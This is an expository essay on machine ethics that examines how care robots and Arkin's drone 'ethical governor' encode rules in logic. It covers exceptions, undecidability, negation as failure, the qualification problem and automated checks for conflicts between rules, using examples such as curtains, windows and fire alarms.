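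Suspending action also has consequences. If R2 stops to ask its overseers whether it may give the painkiller, the patient gets the drug late, which is what O* was supposed to prevent. A care robot halfway through lifting somebody cannot simply freeze. Strictly, the permission policy would also require a proof that suspension is permitted. In practice, the designers have to choose a fallback for each of the robot's activities, such as finishing the lift, lowering the person or calling a nurse, and check it against the code like any other action.

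The overseers then have to encode their answer in the rule base. If they decide that the action is permissible, they can add a premise, and the robot will find a proof that it is. If they notice that something the robot already does is wrong, they have to delete or rewrite one of the premises that permit it, because under the permission policy adding a premise won't stop the robot.

### Arkin's ethical governor

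Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues built a combined test of this kind for armed drones, with funding from the US Army Research Office. They called the system an ethical governor, after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. The governor sits between the drone's control system and its weapons, and allows or blocks any shot the control system proposes, as Arkin explains in the Robohub interview *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017).

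The governor first turns sensor data and mission information into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone". It then compares these with two sets of constraints, prohibitions and obligations. The prohibitions come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. One of them forbids an attack if the drone has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. The obligations, such as the obligation to engage enemy convoys, come from the rules of engagement.

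Once the mission has authority to use lethal force, the governor permits an attack only if all of the following hold:

- The drone has identified the target with enough certainty.
- No active prohibition applies.
- At least one active obligation applies.
- Some combination of weapon and release position keeps the expected collateral damage within a set limit.

If any of these conditions fails, the governor blocks the attack. If a constraint is the reason, the governor reports which one to the planning system. The check on prohibitions works like the prohibition policy, since one new fact can stop an attack that would otherwise go ahead. The check on obligations is stricter than the permission policy, because the rules must require an attack, not just allow it. The drone therefore won't attack a target that the rule writers never thought of. This seems the right default for a weapon, but it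 would be a poor one for a robot whose job is to help people.

Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in two simulated scenarios, with a control system set to attack every enemy it identified. In the first, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it was allowed to attack. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In the second, an enemy convoy was passing between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The rules required an attack, so the governor searched for a weapon release position. It rejected one that would have damaged the hospital and chose one that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

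The governor applied its constraints correctly in both cases, but the team had made up the limits on collateral damage for the demonstration. Those limits determined what happened to the taxi, much as the hand-written labels determined the choice of code in the intensive-care ward. The design also assumes that the drone can tell combatants from civilians.

Arkin told Robohub that the prototype was never meant for use in the field, and that such systems belong only in very narrow situations, such as clearing a building or countering a sniper. He did not try to encode all the laws of war. The technology writer Paul Hyman said it was "anyone's guess" whether the Pentagon planned to use the design.

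His group later adapted the governor for people with early Parkinson's disease, who can lose facial expression and so become estranged from their carers. Its rules come from occupational therapy. A robot steps in when, for example, the patient and the carer start shouting at each other or one of them walks out. By 2017 the group was testing it with people aged 50 or over, but not yet with patients.

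### How long the search takes

The constraints in Arkin's prototype are simple combinations of true-or-false statements, so checking them always finishes. A proof search in full first-order logic may run forever, but a robot at a bedside needs an answer in seconds. Its designers therefore have to set a time limit and decide what the robot does if the search hasn't finished by then.

Under the permission policy, a robot that runs out of time before finding a proof does not take the action. It may fail in a duty, but it has not acted without proof that the action is permitted. Under the prohibition policy, it goes ahead, even if another second of searching would have proved the action forbidden. A robot with a slow computer could therefore take a forbidden action that it would have avoided with a faster one, given the same rules and facts.

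One remedy is to search for a proof and a counter-model at the same time, and stop when either search succeeds. Stenseke describes this for propositional dynamic logic, a logic of what programs do, where one of the two searches must eventually succeed. In first-order logic both searches can run forever, because some sentences that do not follow from the premises have only infinite counter-models, which a program cannot find by listing finite ones.

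Another remedy is to use a less expressive logic. The logic in the intensive-care example is decidable, meaning that a program can always determine whether a formula is a theorem. Small changes can make a logic undecidable. Stenseke cites a proof that satisfiability is undecidable for a closely related logic of what agents see to.

Reasoning in a decidable logic can also be slow. Thirty statements can be true or false in 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion. Good provers rarely have to check them all, but no known method for ordinary propositional logic avoids exponential running time in the worst case, and most modal logics are thought to be harder still. Bringsjord and colleagues expect slow searches to be a real difficulty, but they count on ethical codes being fairly small and theorem provers continuing to get faster.

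A robot could avoid searching if its designers stored the right action for every possible situation. Stenseke points out that it could then respond in constant time, however many rules there were. But storing the answers would take more memory, and people would have to work them all out beforehand.

### A choice that no program can always get right

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argue that some moral choices are beyond any computer, however much time it has. They build up to this through variations on the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley from one group of people to another. In the first three cases, which are as hard for people as for robots, there is no right option, or the right option depends on what somebody will do later or on a fact that nobody at the scene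 knows.

In the fourth case, no program can make the right choice every time, even though one option is clearly right, the robot has all the information, and nothing happens by chance. An engineer with a criminal past has written the software for a railway switch, and she hands over the complete code. The robot has to decide whether to detain her. It should keep her in custody if some input would make the software send a trolley towards the workers on a closed track, and release her if no input would.

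The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case. Now take any program B and any input y, and write the software for the switch as follows:

1. Given an input that is n symbols long, run B on y for n steps.
2. If B stops within those steps, send the trolley towards the workers.
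3. Otherwise, set the switch safely.

Some input makes this software dangerous exactly when B eventually stops on y. A robot that could always judge the software correctly could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The engineer's promise that her software has no endless loops doesn't help, because the software above always finishes quickly. The difficulty is that it has infinitely many possible inputs.

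The robot can test one input after another and will eventually find the fatal input if the software is dangerous, but if the software is harmless, the robot may go on testing forever. So a robot that holds the engineer until it has proved her software safe may never release her, even if she is innocent, and a robot that releases engineers after a fixed time will release some saboteurs.

The same limit applies to nonmonotonic systems and to neural networks running on ordinary computers, so it doesn't depend on monotonicity or even on the use of rules. It is a result about the worst case. Englert and colleagues grant that such cases may be rare and contrived, though they add that "rare" is hard to define when there are infinitely many programs. A real switch controller has finite memory, so a checker could in principle examine every state it can be in, although there might be far too many to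 check in practice.

People arguably face the same limit, though Englert and colleagues deliberately make no claim about a human guard in the robot's place. If the guard had an infallible step-by-step method for checking software, a programmer could give it to the robot, which Turing's result rules out. The guard could do better only through insight that no program can reproduce, and nobody has shown that people have this. Stenseke takes a similar view, provided that human moral thinking is a form of computation, an assumption he calls speculative. He adds that a moral theory meant to guide action should not demand calculations that its followers cannot carry out.

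Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, sees a real difference between a human operator and a drone's program. He imagines a drone on its way to bomb an airbase when civilians gather near the target. He argues that a human operator would always reach a new decision, even if it was to carry on. The drone's program might calculate forever, and the drone would strike because the program had not produced a new decision. He directs the argument at machines that learn their morals from data and leaves open how far it applies to machines with explicit rules.

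The argument doesn't seem to work for either kind. The halting problem rules out a general test for whether any given program will stop. Engineers can still write a particular program that always stops, for example by adding a timer that aborts the mission after two seconds. The timer guarantees a decision, though not a correct one, and the human operator isn't guaranteed to decide correctly either.

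Englert and colleagues worry more about how people might use their theorem. A government could excuse a robot's war crime as a mathematically unavoidable exception. One of the rules they propose to prevent abuse would require whoever supplies the software to also supply a computer-checkable proof that it meets its specification. This rule would also help with the engineer and her switch, because the robot would no longer have to judge every possible program. It would only have to check a finished proof, which always comes to an end, even where finding one might not. However, the robot would reject some harmless software whose suppliers could not prove it safe.

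## Writing exceptions into the rules

For one resident, Maria, the plain curtain rule can be written as a → o, where a means that she asks the robot to open her curtains and o means that the robot ought to open them. The robot can prove o from a and the rule, and it still can after learning that Maria is undressed.

The obvious response is to add a second rule for undressed residents. Let d mean that Maria is dressed, so that ¬d means she is undressed. The premises are now:

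1. a → o
2. ¬d → ¬o
3. a
4. ¬d

Lines 1 and 3 imply o, while lines 2 and 4 imply ¬o. A person would read line 2 as an exception to line 1, but classical logic is monotonic, so adding line 2 cannot remove the conclusion o. Both conclusions stand, and from the contradiction the robot can prove anything.

If the robot has lines 1 to 3 but has not yet looked at Maria, it can prove d, that she is dressed. Her request implies o, and by line 2, o would be false if she were undressed. Together the two rules imply that no undressed resident ever asks for open curtains, and the robot will treat this as a fact about the nursing home.

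The designers could avoid the contradiction by using a separate letter, n, for "the robot ought not to open the curtains", and writing line 2 as ¬d → n. Then o and n are logically consistent, but the robot has two duties and cannot fulfil both. Because adding a rule fails with either encoding, the designers have to change line 1 so that a request alone no longer proves o.

### What "unless" means

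The full curtain rule attaches its exceptions with the word "unless". *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* argues that "A unless B" means "A if not B", but not "A if and only if not B". Its example is "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome", which implies that Ana attends if she is not in Rome. The sentence also suggests that she stays away if she is in Rome, but this is only what the philosopher Paul Grice called a conversational implicature, something listeners infer that is not part of the meaning. Grice's test is whether the speaker can cancel the suggestion without contradiction, and here the speaker can do so by adding that Ana might join remotely from Rome.

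The remaining reading, ¬B → A, is the one the logician W. V. O. Quine recommended. It is equivalent to "A or B", so it has the strange result that "A unless B" and "B unless A" mean the same thing.

On the "if and only if" reading of the curtain rule, "unless she is undressed" would rule out opening the curtains for any undressed resident, and the later clause about distress would contradict it. On Quine's reading, the phrase leaves the undressed case open, and the clause beginning "in which case" covers that case. "A unless B, in which case C" therefore means (¬B → A) ∧ (B → C).

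*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* argues that a chain of bare "unless" clauses is ambiguous. "p unless q unless r" could mean p ∨ q ∨ r or (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r), which are not equivalent. The paper proposes replacing "unless" with "if … then … else". This is good advice for people drafting rules, but it changes little here, because (¬B → A) ∧ (B → C) already means "if B then C, else A".

The replacement also needs care because its general pattern begins "if c₀ then a₀, else if c₁ then a₁", where c₀ was the trigger of the original rule. If c₀ is Maria's request, the robot opens the curtains whenever she asks and checks whether she is dressed only when she has not asked. The worked version of the curtain rule avoids this problem because it leaves out the request and first checks whether she is dressed.

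### The compiled rule

The general pattern is a default response followed by any number of exceptions:

IF C₀ THEN O₀, UNLESS C₁ IN WHICH CASE O₁, …, UNLESS Cₙ IN WHICH CASE Oₙ

Each C is a condition and each O an obligation. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* treats each exception as an exception to the response just before it. With two exceptions, the structure is:

C₀ → (O₀ unless C₁, in which case (O₁ unless C₂, in which case O₂))

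To compile this into classical logic, one applies the definition of "unless … in which case" twice and merges the nested conditions, since C₀ → (¬C₁ → O₀) is the same as C₀ ∧ ¬C₁ → O₀. The result is three ordinary conditionals:

- C₀ ∧ ¬C₁ → O₀
- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ → O₁
- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ → O₂

In longer chains too, the line for each response requires its own condition and all earlier ones to hold, and the next one to fail.

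The curtain rule needs two more letters. Let h mean that Maria is highly distressed, and s that the robot ought to tell her it cannot open the curtains while she is undressed. Then C₀ is a, C₁ is ¬d and C₂ is h, and the compiled rule is:

(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

When Maria has asked, it gives these verdicts:

| Dressed? | Highly distressed? | The robot's duty |
|---|---|---|
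| yes | no | open (o) |
| yes | yes | open (o) |
| no | no | keep shut and explain (n and s) |
| no | yes | open (o) |

If she has not asked, the rule implies no duty. No two of the three guards (the parts of the conditionals before the arrows) can be true together, so the rule never implies both o and n. It also implies no unintended duties. When Maria is dressed and distressed, for example, some interpretation makes the rule true and both n and s false, so neither follows.

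The logic is exactly as monotonic as before. The robot no longer has anything to withdraw when it learns that Maria is undressed, because it could not prove o from her request alone. (If she undresses after the robot has recorded d, the robot must delete d. Keeping it alongside ¬d would be a contradiction.)

Exceptions that the designers have listed need no special logic when the robot knows whether each condition holds. People who say that classical logic cannot handle exceptions overlook this. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* uses the same compilation in a robot for diabetes patients at a rehabilitation centre, and finds that checking the rules adds negligible delay. The robot has nine rules, none with more than three exceptions.

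### Which exception wins

In the nested scheme, an exception counts only if all the earlier ones hold. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* uses another convention, in which the last true exception in the chain decides the response, whatever the earlier ones are. So do Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard, in *Towards Efficient Norm-Aware Robots’ Decision Making Using Datalog*. They test the last exception first, which turns the curtain rule into:

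(a ∧ h → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬h ∧ ¬d → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬h ∧ d → o)

The verdicts are the same as in the table. The conventions could differ only when Maria is distressed but dressed, and in that case both have the robot open the curtains.

With other rules they do disagree. At mealtimes, if a patient is not ready to eat, the rehabilitation robot gives a reminder. If the patient is asleep, it wakes them gently instead. If they are in REM sleep, it lets them sleep and informs a nurse. The last exception is for patients at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), for whom it alerts the nurse. Here is what it does for a patient who is at risk:

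| The patient is | Nested exceptions | Last true exception wins |
|---|---|---|
| awake | reminds them to eat | alerts the nurse |
| asleep, but not in REM sleep | wakes them gently | alerts the nurse |
| in REM sleep | alerts the nurse | alerts the nurse |

Because the robot uses the nested scheme, under this rule it alerts the nurse to the danger only if the patient is in REM sleep. The robot can also raise an alarm based on the health data it monitors through a patient's smartwatch, but whoever added the last exception probably meant it to cover patients who are awake.

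*Runtime Enforcement* defends the nesting for a different rule, about exercise. If a patient does too few repetitions, the robot first offers encouragement, then asks how they are, and only then suspends the session for physical problems. This order keeps it from interrupting someone who merely lacks motivation, and the robot's main program handles severe problems. The order makes sense for a tired patient, but if a patient has done every repetition and is in moderate pain, the rule has the robot wait a minute and show the next exercise.

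The two conventions are easy to confuse. Mirani, in *Towards Incorporating Normative Requirements In Autonomous Systems Using Datalog*, observes that researchers use both arbitrarily and calls them computationally equivalent. The paper then adopts the convention in which the last exception wins, but gives the nested formula. The curtain rule, the usual test case, gives the same result under both conventions, so it would not reveal the mistake. Rule writers could catch it by filling in a table like the one above before anyone writes a formula.

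### What explicit exceptions cost

Compiling a rule makes it longer because the same conditions recur from line to line. A rule with n exceptions contains n + 1 conditions in English, while its nested compilation contains n²/2 + 5n/2 + 1, counting repetitions. A computer can easily handle this quadratic growth. The curtain rule grows from 3 conditions to 8, and a rule with 20 exceptions grows from 21 to 251.

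Writing exceptions into the rules makes them harder to maintain, because a new exception can change existing lines. Mirani and colleagues extend the curtain rule to a home with many rooms by adding that the robot keeps the curtains shut, and says so, if the user is not in the same room as the window. This adds a line to the compiled rule, but it also adds a condition to each of the three old lines, that the user and the window are in the same room. Anyone who had checked the old lines would have to check them again.

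Reasoning from the rules can also be slow. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* proves that deciding whether a set of such rules entails a given duty is coNP-complete. Being in coNP means that whenever the answer is no, a short piece of evidence lets a program confirm it quickly. Here the evidence is a counter-model, which for these rules is an assignment of true and false to the letters. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in coNP, and no known method solves it quickly in every case.

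The problem is hard because a single exception can express so much. The rule "if not p, then r, unless q" compiles to ¬p ∧ ¬q → r, which is equivalent to p ∨ q ∨ r. Rules of this form can therefore encode any list of three-way "or" statements, and deciding what such a list entails is a standard coNP-complete problem. The problem becomes easy if every condition is a negated letter and every obligation is an unnegated one.

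A robot at work usually faces a simpler problem than the general one. If it knows which conditions hold, and no duty is a condition for another, it only has to check which guards are true. Mirani and colleagues make roughly these assumptions, and also require that duties take effect immediately and have no deadlines. They wrote the rules in Datalog, a language for drawing inferences from large collections of facts. Their program took about 12 seconds on a laptop to work out the curtain duties for a million users in ten million rooms.

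Adding rules slowed the system down more than adding facts. The test program gives a user's money to whichever charity has received the fewest donations, and each additional charity is another exception. The system handled up to 1,000 rules in less than 15 minutes. That would be far too long to wait at a bedside, but a care robot with nine rules is a much smaller case.

### When the robot doesn't know whether she is dressed

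Suppose Maria calls out from behind a half-closed door. The robot has the compiled rule and a, but neither d nor ¬d. Two situations fit what it knows:

- Maria is dressed, and the robot ought to open the curtains and has no duty to keep them shut.
- Maria is undressed and calm, and the robot ought to keep them shut and has no duty to open them.

The first is a counter-model to n and the second is a counter-model to o, so the robot can prove neither n nor o. It can prove o ∨ (n ∧ s), which means that it ought either to open the curtains or to keep them shut and explain why, but this does not determine which it should do.

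Some missing facts make no difference. If the robot can hear that Maria is highly distressed, it can prove o without seeing whether she is dressed, because it should open the curtains if she is dressed and also if she is undressed and highly distressed. If it knows only that she is calm, it cannot determine whether to open them.

Under the plain rule, a resident's request was enough for the robot to prove that it should open the curtains. The exception protects undressed residents, but it also affects dressed ones, because the robot must now establish that they are dressed.

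*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* also gives the curtain rule as programs in Prolog and answer set programming, two forms of logic programming. In these programs the robot never gets stuck, because "not d" has a different meaning and is true whenever the program cannot derive d. This is negation as failure, which Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, describes as inferring not-P when every possible proof of P fails.

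Both programs represent an undressed user by leaving out the fact that the user is dressed. So if Maria asks from behind the door, they conclude n and s, and the robot keeps the curtains shut and tells her it cannot open them while she is undressed, even though she may be dressed. When the camera sees her clearly and supplies d, the programs conclude o and no longer conclude n and s. Adding a premise has removed earlier conclusions, so the reasoning is no longer monotonic. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* likewise explains that definite clauses, which are simple if-then rules, are monotonic until one adds negation as failure. The programs agree with the classical formula only when the robot has all the facts.

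Datalog also treats a missing fact as false, so the mistake the robot makes depends on which predicate its designers choose. Mirani and colleagues use "dressed", so a robot with a broken camera keeps the curtains shut. Mirani's later paper uses "underdressed", and a robot with the same broken camera opens the curtains because it finds no report that the user is underdressed. The two rules read almost alike in English, so a committee that approved one would probably approve the other.

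All these programs use a positive predicate for distress, so they always treat a resident as calm when no distress is reported. If the distress detector fails, the robot refuses a frantic, undressed resident, and its record of the derivation shows no error.

One remedy is to use two kinds of negation. In *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991) point out that traditional logic programs cannot deal directly with incomplete information, and add classical negation alongside negation as failure. The designers can then distinguish a resident the robot knows to be undressed from one it does not know to be dressed. They can also write a rule that the robot should ask a resident if it can derive neither that she is dressed nor that she is undressed, and this duty lapses once she answers.

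Designers who want to stay with classical logic can get a similar result by having the vision software always report one of three values: dressed, undressed or unsure. Because "unsure" is then a fact like any other, they can list it as an exception with its own response. The nonmonotonic step still happens, but outside the logic, when the software gets a clearer view and replaces "unsure" with "dressed".

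Even with a perfect view, the robot still needs to know how much clothing counts as being dressed. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* treats being dressed as a matter of degree. In its example, the user sets a threshold of 0.8 and gives each kind of garment a value. A T-shirt (0.4) and trousers (0.5) together meet the threshold, and so does a nightgown (0.8) on its own, but a hat and one sock do not. The d in the formula therefore depends on these choices, which somebody has to make before the robot can apply the compiled rule.

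### The qualification problem

The people who wrote the curtain rule stopped at two exceptions, but the robot should presumably also leave the curtains alone if the rail is about to come down, if Maria's roommate has a migraine, or if a window cleaner is outside. The computer scientist John McCarthy met this difficulty after proposing, in 1960, a program that would choose its actions by deducing what it should do. His paper *Circumscription* calls it the qualification problem: fully stating the conditions under which an action succeeds seems to take an impractical number of qualifications.

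His example is crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. One can keep adding requirements until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another.

McCarthy illustrates this with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a two-person boat, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. He imagines someone who suggests using a bridge half a mile upstream, since the puzzle does not rule one out. If you exclude bridges, they propose a helicopter. If you tell them the solution, they object that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. They are logically right each time, because nothing in the puzzle entails that there is no bridge or sea monster. People still solve the puzzle without being given a list of things to ignore.

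The list of exceptions may never be complete, which would be a problem for any fixed set of rules. But even a complete list is hard to use for a robot that acts on proofs in classical logic. The robot has to prove that each exception is absent before it can prove the ordinary duty, so it cannot just assume, for example, that the rail is sound.

Suppose a rule has 20 exceptions, any one of which cancels the duty, so the line for the ordinary case has 20 guards. If no exception applies and the robot establishes each guard 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will establish all 20 with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. In nearly one case in five, the robot cannot prove that it should open the curtains, even though no exception applies. With 100 guards, it would succeed only about 37% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time with 20 guards, it would have to establish each one about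 99.95% of the time.

Assuming that the guards fail independently may make the result look worse than it is. Several guards might depend on the same camera and fail together when the room is dark. If all the guards always failed together, the robot would still succeed 99% of the time. A real robot's success rate would probably fall between 99% and the rate calculated under independence.

The order in which the rule tests its exceptions also matters here. In a nested chain, the line for the ordinary response requires only that the request was made and that the first exception does not hold. This makes ordinary cases easy to prove, but it also means the mealtime rule can miss a patient at risk of hypoglycaemia. If the last true exception determines the response instead, an exception can apply even when the earlier ones are false, but the robot must rule out every exception before it gives the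 ordinary response.

McCarthy wanted a program that would use the boat unless something prevented it, and would assume nothing did unless the facts it had implied otherwise. He showed that adding sentences or ordinary rules of inference to classical logic could not give it this ability. The logic would still be monotonic, so the conclusion that the boat is usable would still follow after the fact that it leaks was added. His own solution, circumscription, was one of the first logics designed to allow such conclusions to be withdrawn. With a logic of this kind, the robot could open Maria's curtains without first proving that the rail was sound, and would stop assuming it was sound if a nurse mentioned that it was loose.

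## Finding and settling conflicts between rules

The two unrepaired curtain rules, "open them if she asks" and "keep them shut if she is undressed", are consistent on their own and contradict each other only when an undressed resident asks for the curtains to be opened. A rule base like this can pass a consistency check and run for months before some combination of facts produces a contradiction. A rule base that is inconsistent on its own has no model and fails from the first day, so its designers are more likely to notice.

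### A request in freezing weather

Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard (2026), in *SLEECinFRET*, give another example from a nursing home. Under the home's general rule, the robot does not have to open a window when the temperature is below freezing. Another rule protects residents' autonomy and privacy. If a resident asks, the robot has to open her window, unless she is undressed, in which case it has to leave the window shut.

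Let f mean that it is freezing, a that Maria asks, d that she is dressed, w that the robot ought to open her window, and k that it ought to keep it shut. The rules are then:

1. f → ¬w
2. a ∧ d → w
3. a ∧ ¬d → k

These are consistent, since all three can be true on a warm day. But if Maria is dressed and asks on a freezing day, the robot can prove both w and ¬w.

To find such cases in advance, Mirani and colleagues use a stricter test called realizability. The robot's surroundings determine f, a and d, which are the inputs. The outputs, w and k, are for the rules to settle. Rules are consistent if at least one combination of inputs and outputs makes them all true. They are realizable if every combination of inputs has some combination of outputs that makes them all true. If R stands for all the rules joined by "and", and the quantifiers range over true and false, the two tests are:

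- consistent: ∃f∃a∃d ∃w∃k R
- realizable: ∀f∀a∀d ∃w∃k R

Their tool extends FRET, a program for managing the requirements of safety-critical systems. It finds that the window rules are unrealizable and gives a counterexample in which a resident asks while it is freezing.

Moral philosophers have a similarly weak notion of consistency. According to *Moral Dilemmas* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth Marcus called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world where people can obey all of them in all circumstances. The window rules are consistent by this definition, because there could be a world without frost. A defence lawyer's duties to keep a client's secrets and to be candid with the court are also consistent, because there could be a world where clients never commit perjury. *Moral Dilemmas* points out that this doesn't help a lawyer whose client has just lied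 under oath.

By the principle of explosion, every statement follows from a contradiction. From w and ¬w, which concern only a window, the robot can therefore prove that it ought to give Maria a second dose of her medicine, and also that it has no such duty. Whether it actually derives these conclusions depends on the program. A complete first-order prover searching for a proof that she should get the second dose would eventually find one. A simple rule engine that only applies the listed rules would derive w and ¬w but not the conclusion about the dose.

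As with the curtain rules, the robot can draw unfounded conclusions before a contradiction arises. If it knows that the weather is freezing and that Maria has asked, but has not looked at her, rules 1 and 2 imply that she is undressed.

Mirani and colleagues repair the rules by adding ¬f to the conditions of rules 2 and 3, so that the resident's request counts only when it is not freezing. The rules then pass the realizability check. But on a freezing day, an undressed resident's request no longer creates a duty to keep the window shut, and rule 1 only denies that there is a duty to open it, so nothing forbids the robot to open the window while she is undressed. Adding ¬f to rule 2 alone would have removed the conflict and preserved the duty to keep the window shut. A realizability check cannot detect this kind of mistake, because rules that require too little are easy to satisfy.

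### Conflicts that the notation hides

Mirani and colleagues deliberately use separate symbols for a duty to keep the window shut (k) and the absence of a duty to open it (¬w). They are right that these differ, but separate symbols can hide a conflict, as they did with the curtain rules. If the designers had understood the freezing rule as a duty to keep windows shut and had written f → k, the rules would pass the realizability check, and w and k would both be true when Maria is dressed and asks on a freezing day.

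The designers have to add ¬(w ∧ k) to expose the conflict. This formula rules out conflicting duties about the window, as an axiom of standard deontic logic does for duties in general. It makes sense to include the formula while checking the rules and leave it out of the running robot. Then, if the check has missed a conflict, the robot derives two incompatible duties, which it can detect and report, instead of a contradiction, from which every formula follows.

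Monotonicity is only part of the problem, because the two rules would conflict in any logic. A nonmonotonic logic could withdraw one of the conclusions, but someone would still have to decide which one.

### A fall and a fire

The cooking robot that could not call for help when its user was unconscious comes from a project called ALMI. Its rules also contain a conflict that depends on timing:

- R2: when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
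- R3: when a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless she does not assent, in which case do not call within 4 minutes.

Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and refuses help. R3 then forbids a call until minute 4. What the robot can do about a fire depends on when the alarm sounds:

| Alarm sounds at | R2 requires a call between | Can the robot obey both rules? |
|---|---|---|
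| minute 0 | minutes 0 and 2 | no |
| minute 1 | minutes 1 and 3 | no |
| minute 2 | minutes 2 and 4 | no |
| minute 3 | minutes 3 and 5 | yes, by calling just after minute 4 |

In general, if the alarm sounds at minute t, the robot must call by t + 2, but it has no permitted time to do so if t + 2 ≤ 4. The rules therefore conflict for any alarm in the first two minutes after the fall. For later alarms, the robot can obey both rules by waiting, but the delay is still worrying. If the alarm sounds at two and a half minutes, the robot has to let the fire burn for another minute and a half before it calls.

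These figures follow from the table of rules in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*. The accompanying text gives the ban as three minutes and says that an alarm at any time during it causes the conflict. But with a three-minute ban, the robot would be stuck only if the alarm sounded in the first minute.

The rules can also conflict when the alarm sounds before the fall. Suppose it sounds 90 seconds before, and the robot has not called yet, as R2 allows. When the user falls and refuses help, R2 requires a call within the next 30 seconds, but R3 forbids one for the next four minutes.

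The paper suggests shortening the ban to one minute. If the alarm sounds after the fall, the robot then always has at least a minute in which it is allowed to call. The conflict remains in the case with the earlier alarm, since 30 seconds is less than a minute. A robot that calls as soon as it hears an alarm would avoid this conflict, but R2 does not require that.

The shorter ban also weakens everyone's right to refuse help, though few falls happen during a fire. An exception for fire would be narrower, but it would not work well in this rule language. Under the definitions in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024), a rule's conditions are checked only at the moment the rule is triggered. The robot would check for smoke when the user fell and miss an alarm that began a minute later.

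The implementation in the ALMI paper handles this better by giving the smoke alarm priority while the robot is running. The robot then calls at once if there is a fire, and otherwise respects the refusal. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a similar conflict for another care robot. One rule requires the robot to notify a caregiver, but another blocks the notification to protect the user's autonomy and privacy.

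### Checking a whole rule set

Each of these rules looks sensible by itself, so people reading through a list can easily miss the conflict. Feng and colleagues translate the rules into first-order logic with arithmetic so that a program can search for faults. Every event becomes an object with a time. The rule that the robot should open the curtains within 30 minutes of a dressed user's request becomes, slightly simplified:

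∀x ((Request(x) ∧ Dressed(time(x))) → ∃y (Open(y) ∧ time(x) ≤ time(y) ≤ time(x) + 30))

For every request x at a time when the user is dressed, there is an opening y at most 30 minutes later. A model of such formulas is a history, a sequence of events with their times. Four of the checks add something to the rules and ask whether any history satisfies the result:

| Fault | What the checker adds | The fault exists if |
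|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | the rule's trigger occurs | no history is possible |
| Redundancy | the robot breaks this rule but obeys the rest | no history is possible |
| Over-restriction | some desirable behaviour occurs | no history is possible |
| Insufficiency | some undesirable behaviour occurs | a history is possible |

In a vacuous conflict, triggering a rule always leads to a violation. For example, one rule might require the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, while another forbids it from opening them until 40 minutes after the request.

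Suppose that when asked to open the curtains, the robot must immediately signal that it will, and must open them within 20 minutes of the signal. A separate rule to open them within 30 minutes of the request is then redundant. If the robot instead had 40 minutes after the signal, the 30-minute rule would not be redundant, because it would set an earlier deadline.

Rules are over-restrictive if they prevent something the robot is supposed to do. Suppose the robot has to call for support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. It then has to leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it cannot stay with the user for half an hour, even if everyone wants it to. ALMI's rule about falls is over-restrictive in the case of unconscious users.

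The curtain formula above is insufficient because it requires the robot to open the curtains for dressed users but does not forbid opening them for undressed ones. If the designers list this as a concern, the checker can produce a history in which the robot exposes someone without breaking the rule. But people have to think of a behaviour before they can test it for either insufficiency or over-restriction.

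Conflicts like the fall and the fire, which Feng and colleagues call situational, are harder to find. In a situational conflict, the robot has broken no rule so far, but every possible continuation breaks one. To detect one directly, a checker would have to find such a past and check every possible continuation. Feng and colleagues' program instead looks for a duty whose whole time window is covered by bans, as R3 covers the two minutes that R2 allows. Every conflict it reports is real, but it misses conflicts in which no duty is directly blocked, so finding none does not prove that the rules are free of situational conflicts.

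Eight people, among them an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules for nine systems, ranging from a dressing robot to a forest agent that treats tree diseases. They reviewed the rules by hand before running the checker. It took less than a minute for each system and found:

- no vacuous conflicts
- 20 situational conflicts
- 8 redundant rules
- 2 cases of over-restriction
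- 38 cases of insufficiency, plus 6 that the rule writers dismissed as spurious

These come to 68 genuine faults, although the paper's abstract gives 62. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports only 40 for what seem to be the same 233 rules.

There were 20 situational conflicts and no vacuous ones, which suggests that careful readers notice a rule that can never work but miss rules that clash only in particular circumstances. Each situational conflict involved two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions that the robot could measure. The rule writers were co-authors of the paper and may have been unusually favourable to the tool, but they did not build it.

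People usually fixed a fault by adding a rule (60% of changes) or refining one (23%), and deleted rules only 10% of the time. Rule sets therefore tend to grow as people repair them, and each new rule can conflict with the old ones.

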